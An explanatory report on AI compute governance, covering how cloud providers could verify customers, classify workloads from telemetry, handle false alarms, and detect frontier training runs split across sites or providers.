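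Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud providers adopt banks' practice of "enhanced due diligence" for their largest or riskiest customers. This can include commissioning an intelligence report on the customer and its owners, which would be far too expensive for everyone who rents a server but is easier to justify for a handful of customers who each spend tens of millions of dollars.

These checks are most likely to fail against a shell company, which exists mainly to conceal who is behind it. Its registration may be genuine, and its director may be a real person who has agreed to sign any document they are sent. Egan and Heim hoped that the Treasury rule, then due to take effect in January 2024, would help by making companies report their owners. They still expected determined buyers to hide because advanced AI is so valuable, and suggested that government investigators carry out their own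 spot checks.

In the Supermicro case, the alleged front company's lack of space for servers could have revealed that it was a front. A company that rents compute doesn't need that space, so a cloud provider can't rely on the same sign. The provider would learn more by asking who the customer's engineers are, since a company training a frontier model would normally have some.

The checks also reduce customers' privacy. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* cites an objection from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, that cloud KYC conflicts with other rules, including those on privacy. The objection seems stronger if providers check every cloud customer than if they check only the few who order tens of thousands of chips.

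### What the network traffic reveals

Identity checks establish who signed the contract. Network traffic can show which machines are working together, but how much it shows depends on where it is measured.

A cloud provider can learn the most from inside the cluster, where the switches that connect the servers can copy parts of the passing data to a separate machine for analysis. The resulting records typically include each transfer's start time, duration and size, the addresses at both ends, and the switches it passed through. In *LLMPrism* (2025), Jiang, Ren and colleagues, several of whom work for Huawei's cloud business, used these records to find slow or faulty connections on a large training platform. The platform's engineers otherwise knew only which machines each customer had rented, not how many jobs the customer was running or on which machines.

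Chips working on different jobs have no need to exchange data, so the software first puts any two chips that communicate into the same group. If chip A sends data to chip B, and B sends data to C, all three belong together. This step can split one job into several groups, because chips in the same server can exchange data without using a switch. A job that occupies eight chips in each of a hundred servers, for example, might look like eight separate groups. The provider knows which server each chip is in and can see that all eight groups occupy the same hundred servers, so the software merges them.

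Jiang and colleagues report that this method identified every job correctly from a single minute of traffic. They tested it on their own platform, which was built for training and served internal users and partner organisations, so the result is weak evidence of how well a provider could distinguish training from other work or catch someone trying to hide it. The result does show that a provider can find the boundaries of a job without reading any of its content. The same method might expose two accounts with different names whose machines were working on one model, if both were in the same provider's cluster.

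Providers also meter the data entering and leaving their premises, and sometimes charge for it. Heim and colleagues suggest that the volume and timing of this traffic could help show whether machines elsewhere had taken part in a training run. A model with 405 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up about 810 gigabytes. The provider's meter would record a transfer of that size if somebody copied the model to another site, but a routine backup would look much the same. If the data went to another cloud company, the first provider could probably recognise that company's address without learning which of the company's customers had received the data.

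On the public internet, an internet provider carries traffic for many unrelated customers. Encryption hides the content, so the provider sees only how much data passed, when, and between which addresses. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, considers monitoring at this level a weak way to detect training. The largest cloud companies also run private lines between their own sites, which carry traffic that an internet provider does not see.

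### Whole machines, landlords and sublets

A provider usually runs a hypervisor on its servers, a layer of software that divides a machine among customers or jobs and keeps them apart. According to AWS's *Host and Instance Features*, a server reserved for a single customer can still have a hypervisor, but a "bare metal" server has none. The customer controls all the software on a bare metal server, and Heim and colleagues consider it difficult for the provider to collect chip utilisation and operation counts from one. The provider still controls the network and knows how many machines it has rented out.

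A bare-metal provider may also be able to monitor its servers without going through the customer's operating system. Lambda, a specialist AI cloud, keeps control of a small management computer attached to each of its bare-metal servers, which lets it monitor the hardware's health and control how the server starts up. Such a provider can therefore still monitor the chips, though it loses most of its view of the work they do. Lambda also says that at the largest scale it is rarely a customer's only provider, and Ansari points out that each provider's records cover only its own business.

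A provider knows even less when the customer owns the servers and pays only to have them housed, an arrangement called colocation. The provider supplies space, cooling and electricity. It knows the customer's name and the size of the customer's power connection, but it doesn't bill by the chip-hour and may not know what model of chip is in the racks. Its best evidence of what the servers are doing comes from the electricity meter. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes simulations in which training could often be recognised from a facility's power readings alone, without trusting the operator.

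These arrangements can be combined. For example, a landlord might house servers for a specialist cloud, which rents all of them to a larger cloud company, which rents them to a developer. The landlord knows the specialist, and the specialist knows its customer as a famous company whose papers are in order. Only the larger cloud company has the developer's name in its records, and if the specialist runs the hardware, the larger company may have little of the telemetry. All three could check their customers' identities honestly without any one of them knowing both who was using the chips and how.

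A government would then have to decide which of these firms was the provider:

- If the duty falls on the owner of the chips, the government can find the responsible firm from sales records, but that firm may report only the name of a middleman.
- If it falls on whoever deals with the final user, the report will contain the right name. But the government first has to find this firm, which may own no hardware and could be a small reseller in another country.
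- If it falls on every firm in the chain, the government will receive several reports about the same chips. The specialist and the larger cloud company would each report 38,000 H100s, and unless they also reported which machines they meant, the total would come to 76,000.

Egan and Heim define a compute provider broadly, as an entity that gives others access to computing power and infrastructure. Their proposed questions about subletting would help most if customers had to name the final user and report any change. Otherwise a reseller could pass its check in January and have very different customers by March. Resellers also make usage harder to interpret, because the firm that supplies them may see only their total. It could mistake a hundred small customers for one large one, or miss a large developer among a reseller's other customers.

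When a company such as Google trains AI models on its own chips, the cloud provider and the customer are the same company, so an identity check would achieve nothing. The data-centre staff may have excellent telemetry, but they work for the company whose training they would be reporting. Heim and colleagues worry that the two sides of such a business would have an incentive to collude, and suggest protecting whistleblowers or sending in government inspectors.

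## Can a provider recognise a large training run?

A cloud provider usually knows how many chips a customer has rented and for how long, but not what the customer is doing with them. Two techniques could help it find out. Compute accounting estimates how many operations a customer or job has used, and workload classification infers what kind of job it was. Providers can already do the accounting fairly well. Classification has worked in experiments at a far smaller scale than a frontier cluster, and it may not work for reinforcement learning, which uses the hardware much as serving a finished model does.

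### Counting operations

Heim and colleagues distinguish two forms of compute accounting. The theoretical form applies the hardware formula to billing records, with an assumed utilisation. In the empirical form, the provider measures what the chips did, for example by reading their counts of executed instructions or tracking how fast data moved to and from their memory.

Suppose a customer rents 38,000 H100s for 90 days. Traffic records show that 24,000 of the chips worked together on one job for 70 days and then sat idle, while the other 14,000 spent all 90 days on a different job. Counters show that the chips averaged 42% of their 16-bit peak speed on the larger job and 15% on the smaller one.

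| Estimate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical, at peak speed | 38,000 chips, 90 days, 100% | 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Theoretical, with assumed utilisation | 38,000 chips, 90 days, 34% | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Empirical, both jobs | Sum of the two jobs | 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Empirical, larger job only | 24,000 chips, 70 days, 42% | 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP |

A provider that relied on the assumed utilisation would report this customer for reaching 10^26 FLOP. Using the measurements, it could rule out a run of that size on its own hardware without knowing what either job was, because a single job can't use more compute than the customer's total.

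A common utilisation reading shows how much of the time a chip was doing anything, so it can be 100% even when the chip reaches only a third of its peak speed. Erben and colleagues add that when several programs share a chip, current tools cannot measure each program's utilisation separately or distinguish 16-bit training from 8-bit serving. They recommend assuming the smallest number format in use, which may overstate the total computation. They also advise regulators to accept averages for a whole cluster, because with 100,000 chips some hardware fails about every half hour and the logs of individual chips become unwieldy.

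### Telling training from other work

Heim and colleagues expect a frontier training run to differ from other jobs in four ways that a provider can observe.

A customer training a large model will have asked for tens of thousands of chips on a very fast network. A company serving a model needs this less, because it can divide its users among many smaller sites. The training chips will also be about equally busy day and night, whereas chips serving a public chatbot are busier when its users are awake.

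The chips should communicate in a regular pattern. In the simplest arrangement, called data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes a different batch of text. The groups then add up the changes to the weights that each has calculated, so a burst of traffic crosses the cluster after every batch. Developers of very large models also split individual layers between chips, which requires even more frequent exchanges. Little data should enter or leave the cluster during the run, since no users are sending questions to the model.

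None of these signs is conclusive. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips, so a search for clusters of tens of thousands would have missed it, although that run was also much smaller than 10^26 FLOP. A company that uses a finished model to process its own archive could be mistaken for one training a model, because its chips could be steadily busy with hardly any outside traffic. The signs may also change as developers adopt new algorithms and hardware, so providers would have to keep updating their methods.

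Heim and colleagues propose a four-step process for putting classification into practice:

1. The provider lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model at a reasonable cost and speed. Most providers specialise, so the list may be short.
2. It runs or simulates known jobs on each configuration and records the telemetry. Providers with similar hardware could pool these recordings.
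3. It uses the recordings to set thresholds, or to train a machine-learning classifier, and tests the result.
4. When a customer wants one of the listed configurations, the provider verifies the customer's identity and asks what the hardware is for. It then compares the answer with the automated classification and investigates further where the classification is uncertain.

The customer's declaration makes the provider's task easier, because the provider only has to check whether the telemetry is consistent with one stated purpose. A customer who lies has also made a false statement that an investigator can follow up.

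In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose a much simpler rule for the third step, which they use as the basis for a method of detecting runs split between providers. They would set thresholds for a job's total operations, its operations per second and the bandwidth between its servers. A job would be classed as training if it exceeds all three thresholds, as "potentially training" if it exceeds one or two, and as something else if it exceeds none. They argue that a customer can add fake activity to a training run but cannot remove the computation that training needs.

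The rule's weakness is the number of innocent jobs it would catch. Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the 10^26 in the 2023 executive order, so that the rule also catches the parts of a run that has been split up. A customer using 1,000 H100s at 34% utilisation would reach that threshold in about 34 days, whatever the job was. Seferis and Fist accept this because they would rather inspect some jobs needlessly than miss a dangerous one. They argue for the rule by reasoning about possible scenarios and did not test it on real jobs. They point out that the public datasets do not represent frontier training.

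### What the experiments found

One of those datasets, from a university computing cluster called the MIT Supercloud, contains server-level measurements for more than 3,000 jobs that ran on AI chips. Heim and colleagues report that in 2022 Weiss and others used this data to train classifiers, which reached 95% accuracy in distinguishing AI jobs across ten model architectures. Recognising an architecture is a different task from recognising training, so the result mainly shows that telemetry contains a lot of information about a job. Other researchers reached similar accuracy on scientific computing clusters, some using only power draw.

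Heim and colleagues doubt that these results would hold in a commercial cloud. The researchers who produced them mostly ran the jobs themselves, probably with more uniform software and data than real customers use, and covered few types and sizes of hardware.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) comes closer to what a regulator would need, because it tests directly whether a chip is training a model. Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a Blackwell-generation data-centre chip. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that the chips provide anyway, including power, temperature and memory use. None of the readings reveals the customer's code or data. Of the runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as physics simulations and cryptocurrency mining.

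Rahman and Tajdari then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, to classify 30-second stretches of telemetry. It was right 98.2% of the time on runs that were not in its training data. It missed 1.1% of the stretches that came from AI training and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the others as training. It was also at least 99% accurate on undisguised jobs on types of GPU that they had left out of its training data. This partly answers the worry about the narrow range of hardware, because a provider might not need a new classifier for every generation of chips.

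The experiment was still tiny by frontier standards. No machine had more than eight GPUs, while Meta used 16,384 to train Llama 3.1 405B. The experiment took about 117 GPU-hours, or five GPU-minutes per run on average. Larger scale could help a provider, because thousands of chips training together give it more evidence than one chip does. But scale also brings hardware failures, pauses and mixtures of jobs that such short tests would not contain.

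A provider can normally trust telemetry from machines it controls, but a government checking the provider cannot, because the provider's own software reads the counters and could replay old readings from an innocent job. Rahman and Tajdari say the hardware would have to protect the readings from tampering, sign those sent to the inspector and verify that nobody had altered the monitoring software. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) looks for signs of activity in how long a GPU takes to perform computations and access memory. These timings might remain informative even if neither the chip nor its host computer is trustworthy.

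Another solution is to measure a chip's power use from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip was updating the model's weights. Memory speed probably limits this step, so the chip briefly draws less power, and nothing equivalent happens during inference. An inspector would need physical access to attach the probes, and probably a continuing presence on site.

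In both studies, detection stayed high against most attempts to disguise training but fell to around half or lower in the hardest cases.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead checked an H200's current against the work its operator had declared, an approach that resembles the customer declarations in Heim and colleagues' process. He first recorded the current while the chip did the declared work, in this case serving a model or sitting idle. His software then looked for anything that did not match the recording, so it needed no examples of training. It detected all 188 periods of training hidden among the declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The method depends on a complete and honest recording, and an operator who corrupts it can make the monitor fail without any visible sign. The model Kimpson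 used also had only 168 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

If each of 38,000 chips produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the inspector would receive more than 4,000 an hour, though that rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single event. A practical system would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips raising alarms at the same time.

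### The false-alarm problem

An accurate classifier can still produce mostly false alarms if what it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose cloud providers run 10,000 large jobs in a year, 20 of which are frontier training runs, and a classifier is wrong about 5% of each kind of job. It will flag 19 of the 20 frontier runs, but also 499 of the other 9,980 jobs. Only 19 of the 518 flags, or 3.7%, will be correct.

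The 10,000 and the 20 are invented, but any realistic numbers would be similarly lopsided, because frontier runs are a tiny minority of the work on AI chips. The table shows the results under other assumptions. Its second row assumes that the error rates Rahman and Tajdari measured apply to whole jobs.

| Jobs examined | Frontier runs | Frontier runs missed | Other jobs flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
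|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 5% | 5% | 19 | 499 | 3.7% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 1.1% | 3.06% | 20 | 305 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 5% | 0.19% | 19 | 19 | 50% |
| 100 | 20 | 5% | 5% | 19 | 4 | 83% |

Rahman and Tajdari report that 97% of the stretches their classifier labelled as training really were training. But well over half of the runs in their experiment were training runs, and the figure would be far lower in a cloud where training runs were rare.

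Their error rates also apply to 30-second stretches, and a 90-day job contains about 259,000 of these on every chip. At 3.06%, roughly 7,900 of them would look like training even if the job was not training. The provider could remove nearly all of these errors by flagging a job only when most of its stretches looked like training, if the errors were random, but they probably are not. Some kinds of legitimate work may resemble training from beginning to end, and observing them for longer would not correct the error.

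The best remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to use compute accounting first. Most large jobs never come near 10^26 FLOP. If billing records reduced the 10,000 candidates to 100, including all 20 frontier runs, the original classifier with its 5% error would produce only four false flags. This step is necessary anyway, because the classifiers in these experiments recognise training of any size, and a regulator looking for frontier runs has no interest in a company adjusting a small model on a few dozen chips.

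A second check also helps if its errors are independent of the classifier's. Another test with a 5% error rate would reduce the 499 false flags to about 25 and keep 18 of the 19 correct ones. A second classifier using the same telemetry would probably make many of the same mistakes, so asking the customer what it is doing, or who its engineers are, would add more.

The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on what happens after a customer is flagged. Heim and colleagues think that even a 5% error rate may be too high if the provider has to report each flagged customer to a regulator. Seferis and Fist assume that false alarms do fairly little harm, because only a few providers and customers operate at this scale. Both could be right, since an additional question from a provider's sales team is much less of a burden than a government investigation. A provider could therefore set a low threshold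 for asking questions and a much higher one for reporting a customer.

### Why reinforcement learning looks like serving

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task using the same computation it uses to answer a user. It generates one token after another, and its weights do not change. A chip that does only this would never show the dip in power that Gargiulo and Kulp found distinctive. Erben and colleagues describe self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model practises against itself, as relying heavily on "inference-style computation".

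The share of the run that would look like serving depends on how many attempts the developer discards. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the developer trains on every attempt once, generation accounts for two of every eight operations, or 25%. If it generates ten attempts for each one it trains on, generation accounts for 20 of every 26 operations, or 77%. In AlphaGo Zero, which searched many possible continuations before every move, generation's share was over 99%.

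In the case with ten attempts, a provider that classified each chip separately might attribute only 23% of the compute to training. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then appear in the provider's records as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP of training and a large amount of serving. Kimpson's method could have the same problem if a customer had declared that it was serving a model, because generating practice attempts is hard to distinguish from serving.

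Other evidence might still reveal the training. The attempts stay inside the cluster, so there may be little of the outside traffic that users create, although a model practising web browsing would produce plenty. The chips that generate attempts also need fresh copies of the weights from the chips that train the model. Each full copy is about 810 gigabytes for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The method Jiang and colleagues used to group communicating chips might treat both sets of chips as one job.

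These are reasons to think detection is possible, but none of the experiments above provides evidence for it. Gargiulo and Kulp used ordinary fine-tuning, as did Kimpson, and the training jobs that Rahman and Tajdari describe in their main text do not include reinforcement learning. A provider could always fall back on the customer's total compute, which it can count regardless of the training method. But it would then have to flag every company that serves a popular model, which is the problem classification was supposed to solve.

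### Checking a developer's figures

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published Erben and colleagues' study without adopting its conclusions. The study describes several ways a regulator could verify training compute but does not recommend a particular combination. Most of the methods do not depend on a classifier.

If a developer has declared a run, the regulator can compare the parameter-based and hardware-based estimates, and possibly a third based on the electricity used. Erben and colleagues say a discrepancy of more than tenfold would be evidence of non-compliance. That threshold is lenient, since they found that the two main methods differ by at most a factor of two. A developer could understate one estimate fivefold and pass. It could also invent figures that agreed with each other, and the regulator would have no independent measurement to check them against.

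Cloud providers could supply that measurement by telling the regulator the type and size of the developer's jobs. Erben and colleagues consider this technically feasible but legally difficult for the EU, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest that developers could instead voluntarily ask their providers for the records to prove that their declarations are accurate. Honest developers would have good reason to do so. The regulator could learn something from a refusal, but not very much if the developer could plausibly cite commercial secrecy.

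According to the study, a regulator could look for undeclared runs by requiring cloud providers to identify their large customers. It could also map big clusters using public announcements, mandatory reports, chip sales and, as a last resort, satellite images and other intelligence. The 2023 US executive order required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP per second. About 101,000 H100s reach that speed with 16-bit numbers, so the rule would have left out the cluster of 38,000 that could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. A map meant to find undeclared runs would need a lower size limit.

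A regulator could also estimate the compute from the finished model. Researchers have found that a language model's performance improves predictably with training compute, so a model that is unusually capable for its declared compute would deserve a closer look. This method requires no access to hardware and could uncover an undeclared run once the developer released the model. It is imprecise because developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute, and Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the amount needed falls about threefold each year. A regulator that used the previous year's relationship between compute and performance could therefore overestimate an honest developer's compute by a factor of about three.

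Whistleblowers are another possible source of information. An engineer who worked on a hidden run would know its purpose, which cannot be measured with a meter. Erben and colleagues explain that a protection programme would let employees of developers and cloud providers report violations safely, but they leave open whether existing EU law is already sufficient.

### What confidential computing could add

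The H100 and many recent server processors contain a trusted execution environment, the protected area used in confidential computing, which even the machine's owner cannot read. The hardware can use a secret key to sign a statement about the program running inside, and anyone who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature. A customer could use this to show that it had run a particular safety test, or that a training job had used a certain amount of compute, without revealing its code or data.

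This could be especially useful for resolving false alarms. A company serving a chatbot on 38,000 chips could prove that it had run only an approved serving program, without the provider having to inspect anything confidential. The provider could then concentrate on the large customers who offered no proof.

The technique was not ready for this when Heim and colleagues assessed it in 2024. Cloud companies were already selling protected machines, but nobody had fully tested the proofs in commercial use. Proofs about training were also less developed than proofs about finished models. One proposed method for proving which data a developer had trained on required showing the inspector sensitive data. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that integrating the necessary technology into AI chips and servers would take two to four years.

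Even a perfect proof would cover only the chips that produced it, so a developer could report truthfully on one cluster without disclosing another. In reinforcement learning, the program that generates practice attempts may be identical to the one that answers customers, so the proof would also have to show where the output went to distinguish them.

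## Can a training run be split between sites or providers?

Several developers have split training runs, but nobody has published a split run on the scale of the leading models. In the largest public example, volunteers used ordinary internet connections to train a model using about one-eightieth of the compute that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Technology companies also train across several of their own data centres, over much faster private links.

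### In time or in space

A split run is one training run divided among several accounts or providers, for any reason. A developer can train with one provider for a few weeks, save the model and continue with another. The developer can also use several providers at once, while their chips exchange updates to the same model.

A developer can start a run at one provider and finish it at another without new technology. Developers already save regular copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, because hardware fails so often. Each checkpoint holds the weights and some running averages that the training algorithm needs to continue. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 11 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. A full checkpoint is several times larger and might take an hour or more, a trivial delay in a 90-day run. The developer does need a second provider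 with enough free chips at the right moment, and engineers to set up the software again.

The table shows what each of four providers would see if the earlier example, a run on 38,000 H100s that reaches 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, were split among them with no loss of efficiency.

| | Chips at each provider | Time at each provider | Compute each provider could count |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split (one provider) | 38,000 | 90 days | 10^26 FLOP |
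| Split in time | 38,000 | 22.5 days, in turn | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Split in space | 9,500 | 90 days, all at once | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |

A rule that counts each customer's total operations would treat the two splits alike, but a rate threshold, a limit on operations per second, would not. Splitting the run in time leaves the rate at each provider unchanged, so a limit low enough to catch the whole run would also catch every part of it. Splitting it in space cuts the rate at each provider to a quarter, so the parts could fall below that limit.

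### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Splitting a run between sites at the same time is much harder because the chips have to keep exchanging updates to the model. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, and the groups have to combine their changes to every weight after each batch. For a model with 400 billion weights and 16 bits per change, each group must send about 800 gigabytes after every batch and receive the combined result before it continues.

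In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) assumed that each training step takes 26 seconds for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. At that pace, a 90-day run has about 300,000 steps. Sending the changes from just one step would take nearly two hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, which is fast for a household. In their simulation, the sites needed a link of 126.5 gigabits per second to spend even half of their time computing, and 324 gigabits per second to spend 95% of it computing.

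Distance also causes delays. Erdil told Transformer that every connection delays data, and that data travels through fibre at only two-thirds of the speed of light. For sites that exchange data once every 26 seconds, the delay matters less than the amount of data, since 1,000 kilometres of fibre adds only about five milliseconds. Delay matters far more when a developer splits individual layers between chips, because those chips exchange data many times within a single step. Developers usually keep such chips in one building and give each site a complete copy of the model. *Agora* (2026) describes a different approach, in which contributors on the internet each hold only part of the model and heavily compress the signals that pass between the parts.

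### Exchanging updates less often

Low-communication training lets each site work alone for a while before it shares anything. The best-known method comes from Google DeepMind, where Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, set it out as a repeating cycle:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy in the ordinary way for *H* steps, without contacting the others.
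3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved from the starting point.
4. The sites average these movements and use the average to update the shared model. They also add momentum, which carries over some of the direction of earlier updates.
5. Every site replaces its copy with the new shared model and starts again.

If there are *M* sites, θ stands for the shared weights at the start of a cycle and θₘ for site *m*'s weights at the end of it, the average movement is

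**Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)**

Each exchange is as large as before, but it happens only once every *H* steps. With *H* = 100, the average falls from 800 gigabytes per step to 8. In Charles and colleagues' simulation, the sites then needed a link of 2 gigabits per second to spend half their time computing. To spend 95% of their time computing, they needed 34 gigabits per second, only about a tenfold reduction, because the whole update still has to cross the link at once. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy in which the sites send the model in fragments at different times and keep training while each fragment is in transit.

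The copies drift apart between exchanges, so averaging them gives a slightly worse model than constant communication would. Douillard and Feng's team found that exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, by 2.9%. Developers can also shrink each update by rounding the numbers or sending only the largest changes. But *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a paper proposing a looser form of synchronisation, describes DiLoCo's exchanges as still heavy on bandwidth and vulnerable to slow or failed machines.

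### The published runs

The compute figures below come from the parameter formula (6 × parameters × training tokens).

| Work | Parameters | Compute | Arrangement | Reported cost of splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo (2023) | Up to 400 million | Under 10^21 FLOP | 8 copies | None against ordinary training with the same compute |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Up to 112 H100s on three continents | 4–17% of time not spent computing |
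| Charles and colleagues (2025) | Up to 10 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 2 or 4 copies at the largest size | Prediction error 0.19% lower or 0.29% higher |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72.7 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Up to 20 participants at once, each with 8 or more B200s | 5.5% of time not spent computing |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 5 billion in the longest test | 3 × 10^22 FLOP | 8 copies | Average score on text tests of 69.8, against 70.1 |

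In the main DiLoCo experiment, eight copies of a 150-million-parameter model exchanged updates every 500 steps and reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same compute and data. Ordinary training did better, at 14.72, only when it ran for eight times as many steps, which took eight times as long. The result was encouraging, but the largest model in the paper was only a thousandth the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

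Charles and colleagues tested whether the method still worked as models grew. They compared models by their loss, the average error in predicting text. At 10 billion parameters, training two copies gave a loss 0.19% lower than ordinary training, and training four gave one 0.29% higher. A small difference in loss corresponds to a larger difference in compute, because loss falls very slowly as compute increases. According to their fit, loss falls in proportion to N^−0.0953, where *N* is the number of parameters. They increased the training data in proportion to the model's size, so compute rises with *N*². Making up the 0.29% would therefore take about 6% more compute. With eight copies of a 2.4-billion-parameter model, the loss was 1.1% higher, and making that up would take about 26% more compute.

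A split among two or four large sites should thus carry a much smaller penalty than one among many small sites. Charles and colleagues also found that the penalty shrinks as models get bigger. With four copies, it fell from 2% at 35 million parameters to 0.26% at 2.4 billion. But it was 0.18% at 4 billion and 0.29% at 10 billion, so the improvement may have stopped. They did not tune the settings of the two largest models individually, which could also explain why the penalty did not keep falling.

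INTELLECT-1 shows that separate owners can train a model together. The startup Prime Intellect and its partners trained it on chips from 30 independent providers, who joined and left during the run. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) reports that machines worked alone for about 38 minutes between exchanges. The chips spent 96% of their time computing when all of them were in the United States and 83% when they were on several continents. They reached 36–41% of their peak speed, compared with the 38–43% that *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of decentralised training, reports for Llama 3. Every few days the team also handed over work on a small scale by sending a checkpoint to a new machine, which took 30 to 60 minutes.

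The hardware worked well, but the resulting model was weak. It scored 32.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, while Meta's smaller Llama 2 7B scored 41.7%. Meta used different training data and twice as much of it, so the comparison does not show whether splitting the run lowered the score.

Covenant-72B is a better model and a much larger run. Anyone with suitable hardware could contribute, and software on a blockchain scored the contributions and paid for useful ones. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 70 participants over the run, with about 17 contributing at a time on average. Each sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, in compressed form, which made the updates more than 146 times smaller. The paper reports that participants computed for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates.

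Those 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the connection speeds in the paper. At the stated compression, one participant's update is about 2 gigabytes. Downloading 19 of them at 500 megabits per second would take around ten minutes, so the chips would be computing only two-thirds of the time. The figures would fit if the speed limit applied to each chip rather than each participant, but that is not how the paper describes it.

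Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model that Meta trained on almost twice as much text. It did worse on some other tests, including HellaSwag, in which a model chooses a plausible ending for a passage (80.6% against 84.3%). These results show that a run over the internet can produce a respectable model of this size. Splitting the run may still have made the model worse, because developers' training data has improved since 2023 and better data could have offset the loss.

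In Google's latest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, sites do not have to wait for one another. A central program merges whichever updates have arrived, and a site that has fallen behind catches up later. Douillard (2026) reports that Google used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. Google also combined two generations of its chips in a single run without making the model worse. The results for more than a million chips come from simulated failures, since the real experiments used only thousands.

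All these runs are small by frontier standards. Rahman cites Epoch AI estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. GPT-5 would therefore have taken about 140 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 200 times as much. Part of the gap is due to money, because 20 participants with eight chips each have only 160 chips. A company with tens of thousands of chips at each of four sites could attempt a far larger run, and no published result proves that it would fail.

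The compute used in the largest public training run over the internet rose eightfold in about 15 months, from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B. At that pace, such a run would reach 10^26 FLOP around the middle of 2029, though two runs are a poor basis for a forecast. The leading developers will probably have moved much further ahead by then, but a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP would not rise automatically.

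### Training across a laboratory's own sites

The largest developers have a different reason to split their runs. They cannot get enough electricity in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power needed for the largest runs at well above 100 megawatts, and says that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres. Neither company has disclosed the distances, but slides by Kryś and colleagues show a group of Google data centres in Iowa and Nebraska that spans roughly 100 kilometres.

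These companies can solve much of the communication problem by paying for more network capacity. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres. In 2025 Microsoft's Scott Guthrie said the company's network between AI data centres could carry up to 400 terabits per second. One per cent of that capacity would move an 800-gigabyte update in less than two seconds, so Microsoft may not need low-communication training.

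According to Rahman's summary, Epoch AI concluded that developers could feasibly link very large data centres to get around the limits of local power grids. Its example connects 23 sites with 4,800 kilometres of fibre and draws 10 gigawatts in total, an average of about 430 megawatts per site. Epoch warns that its satellite searches may miss data centres below a certain size, but these sites would average several times that size, so splitting a run this way would hardly make it less visible.

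Kryś and colleagues call this "distributed" training, because one organisation coordinates the whole run. They reserve "decentralised" for projects like INTELLECT-1, where a community supplies the chips and aims to do without a central coordinator. Officials can ask Google for the total compute used in a run across its own sites, because Google can count it. A fully decentralised run might have no single organisation to ask and nobody able to switch the training off, although Kryś and colleagues say no project had got that far when they wrote.

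### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

Most of the chips in a reinforcement learning run may not need to share updates with each other, because they only produce attempts, and one attempt doesn't affect the next until the weights change. A site producing attempts only has to send back the text and perhaps a score. A 10,000-token attempt is a few tens of kilobytes, compared with 800 gigabytes for one update to a 400-billion-parameter model.

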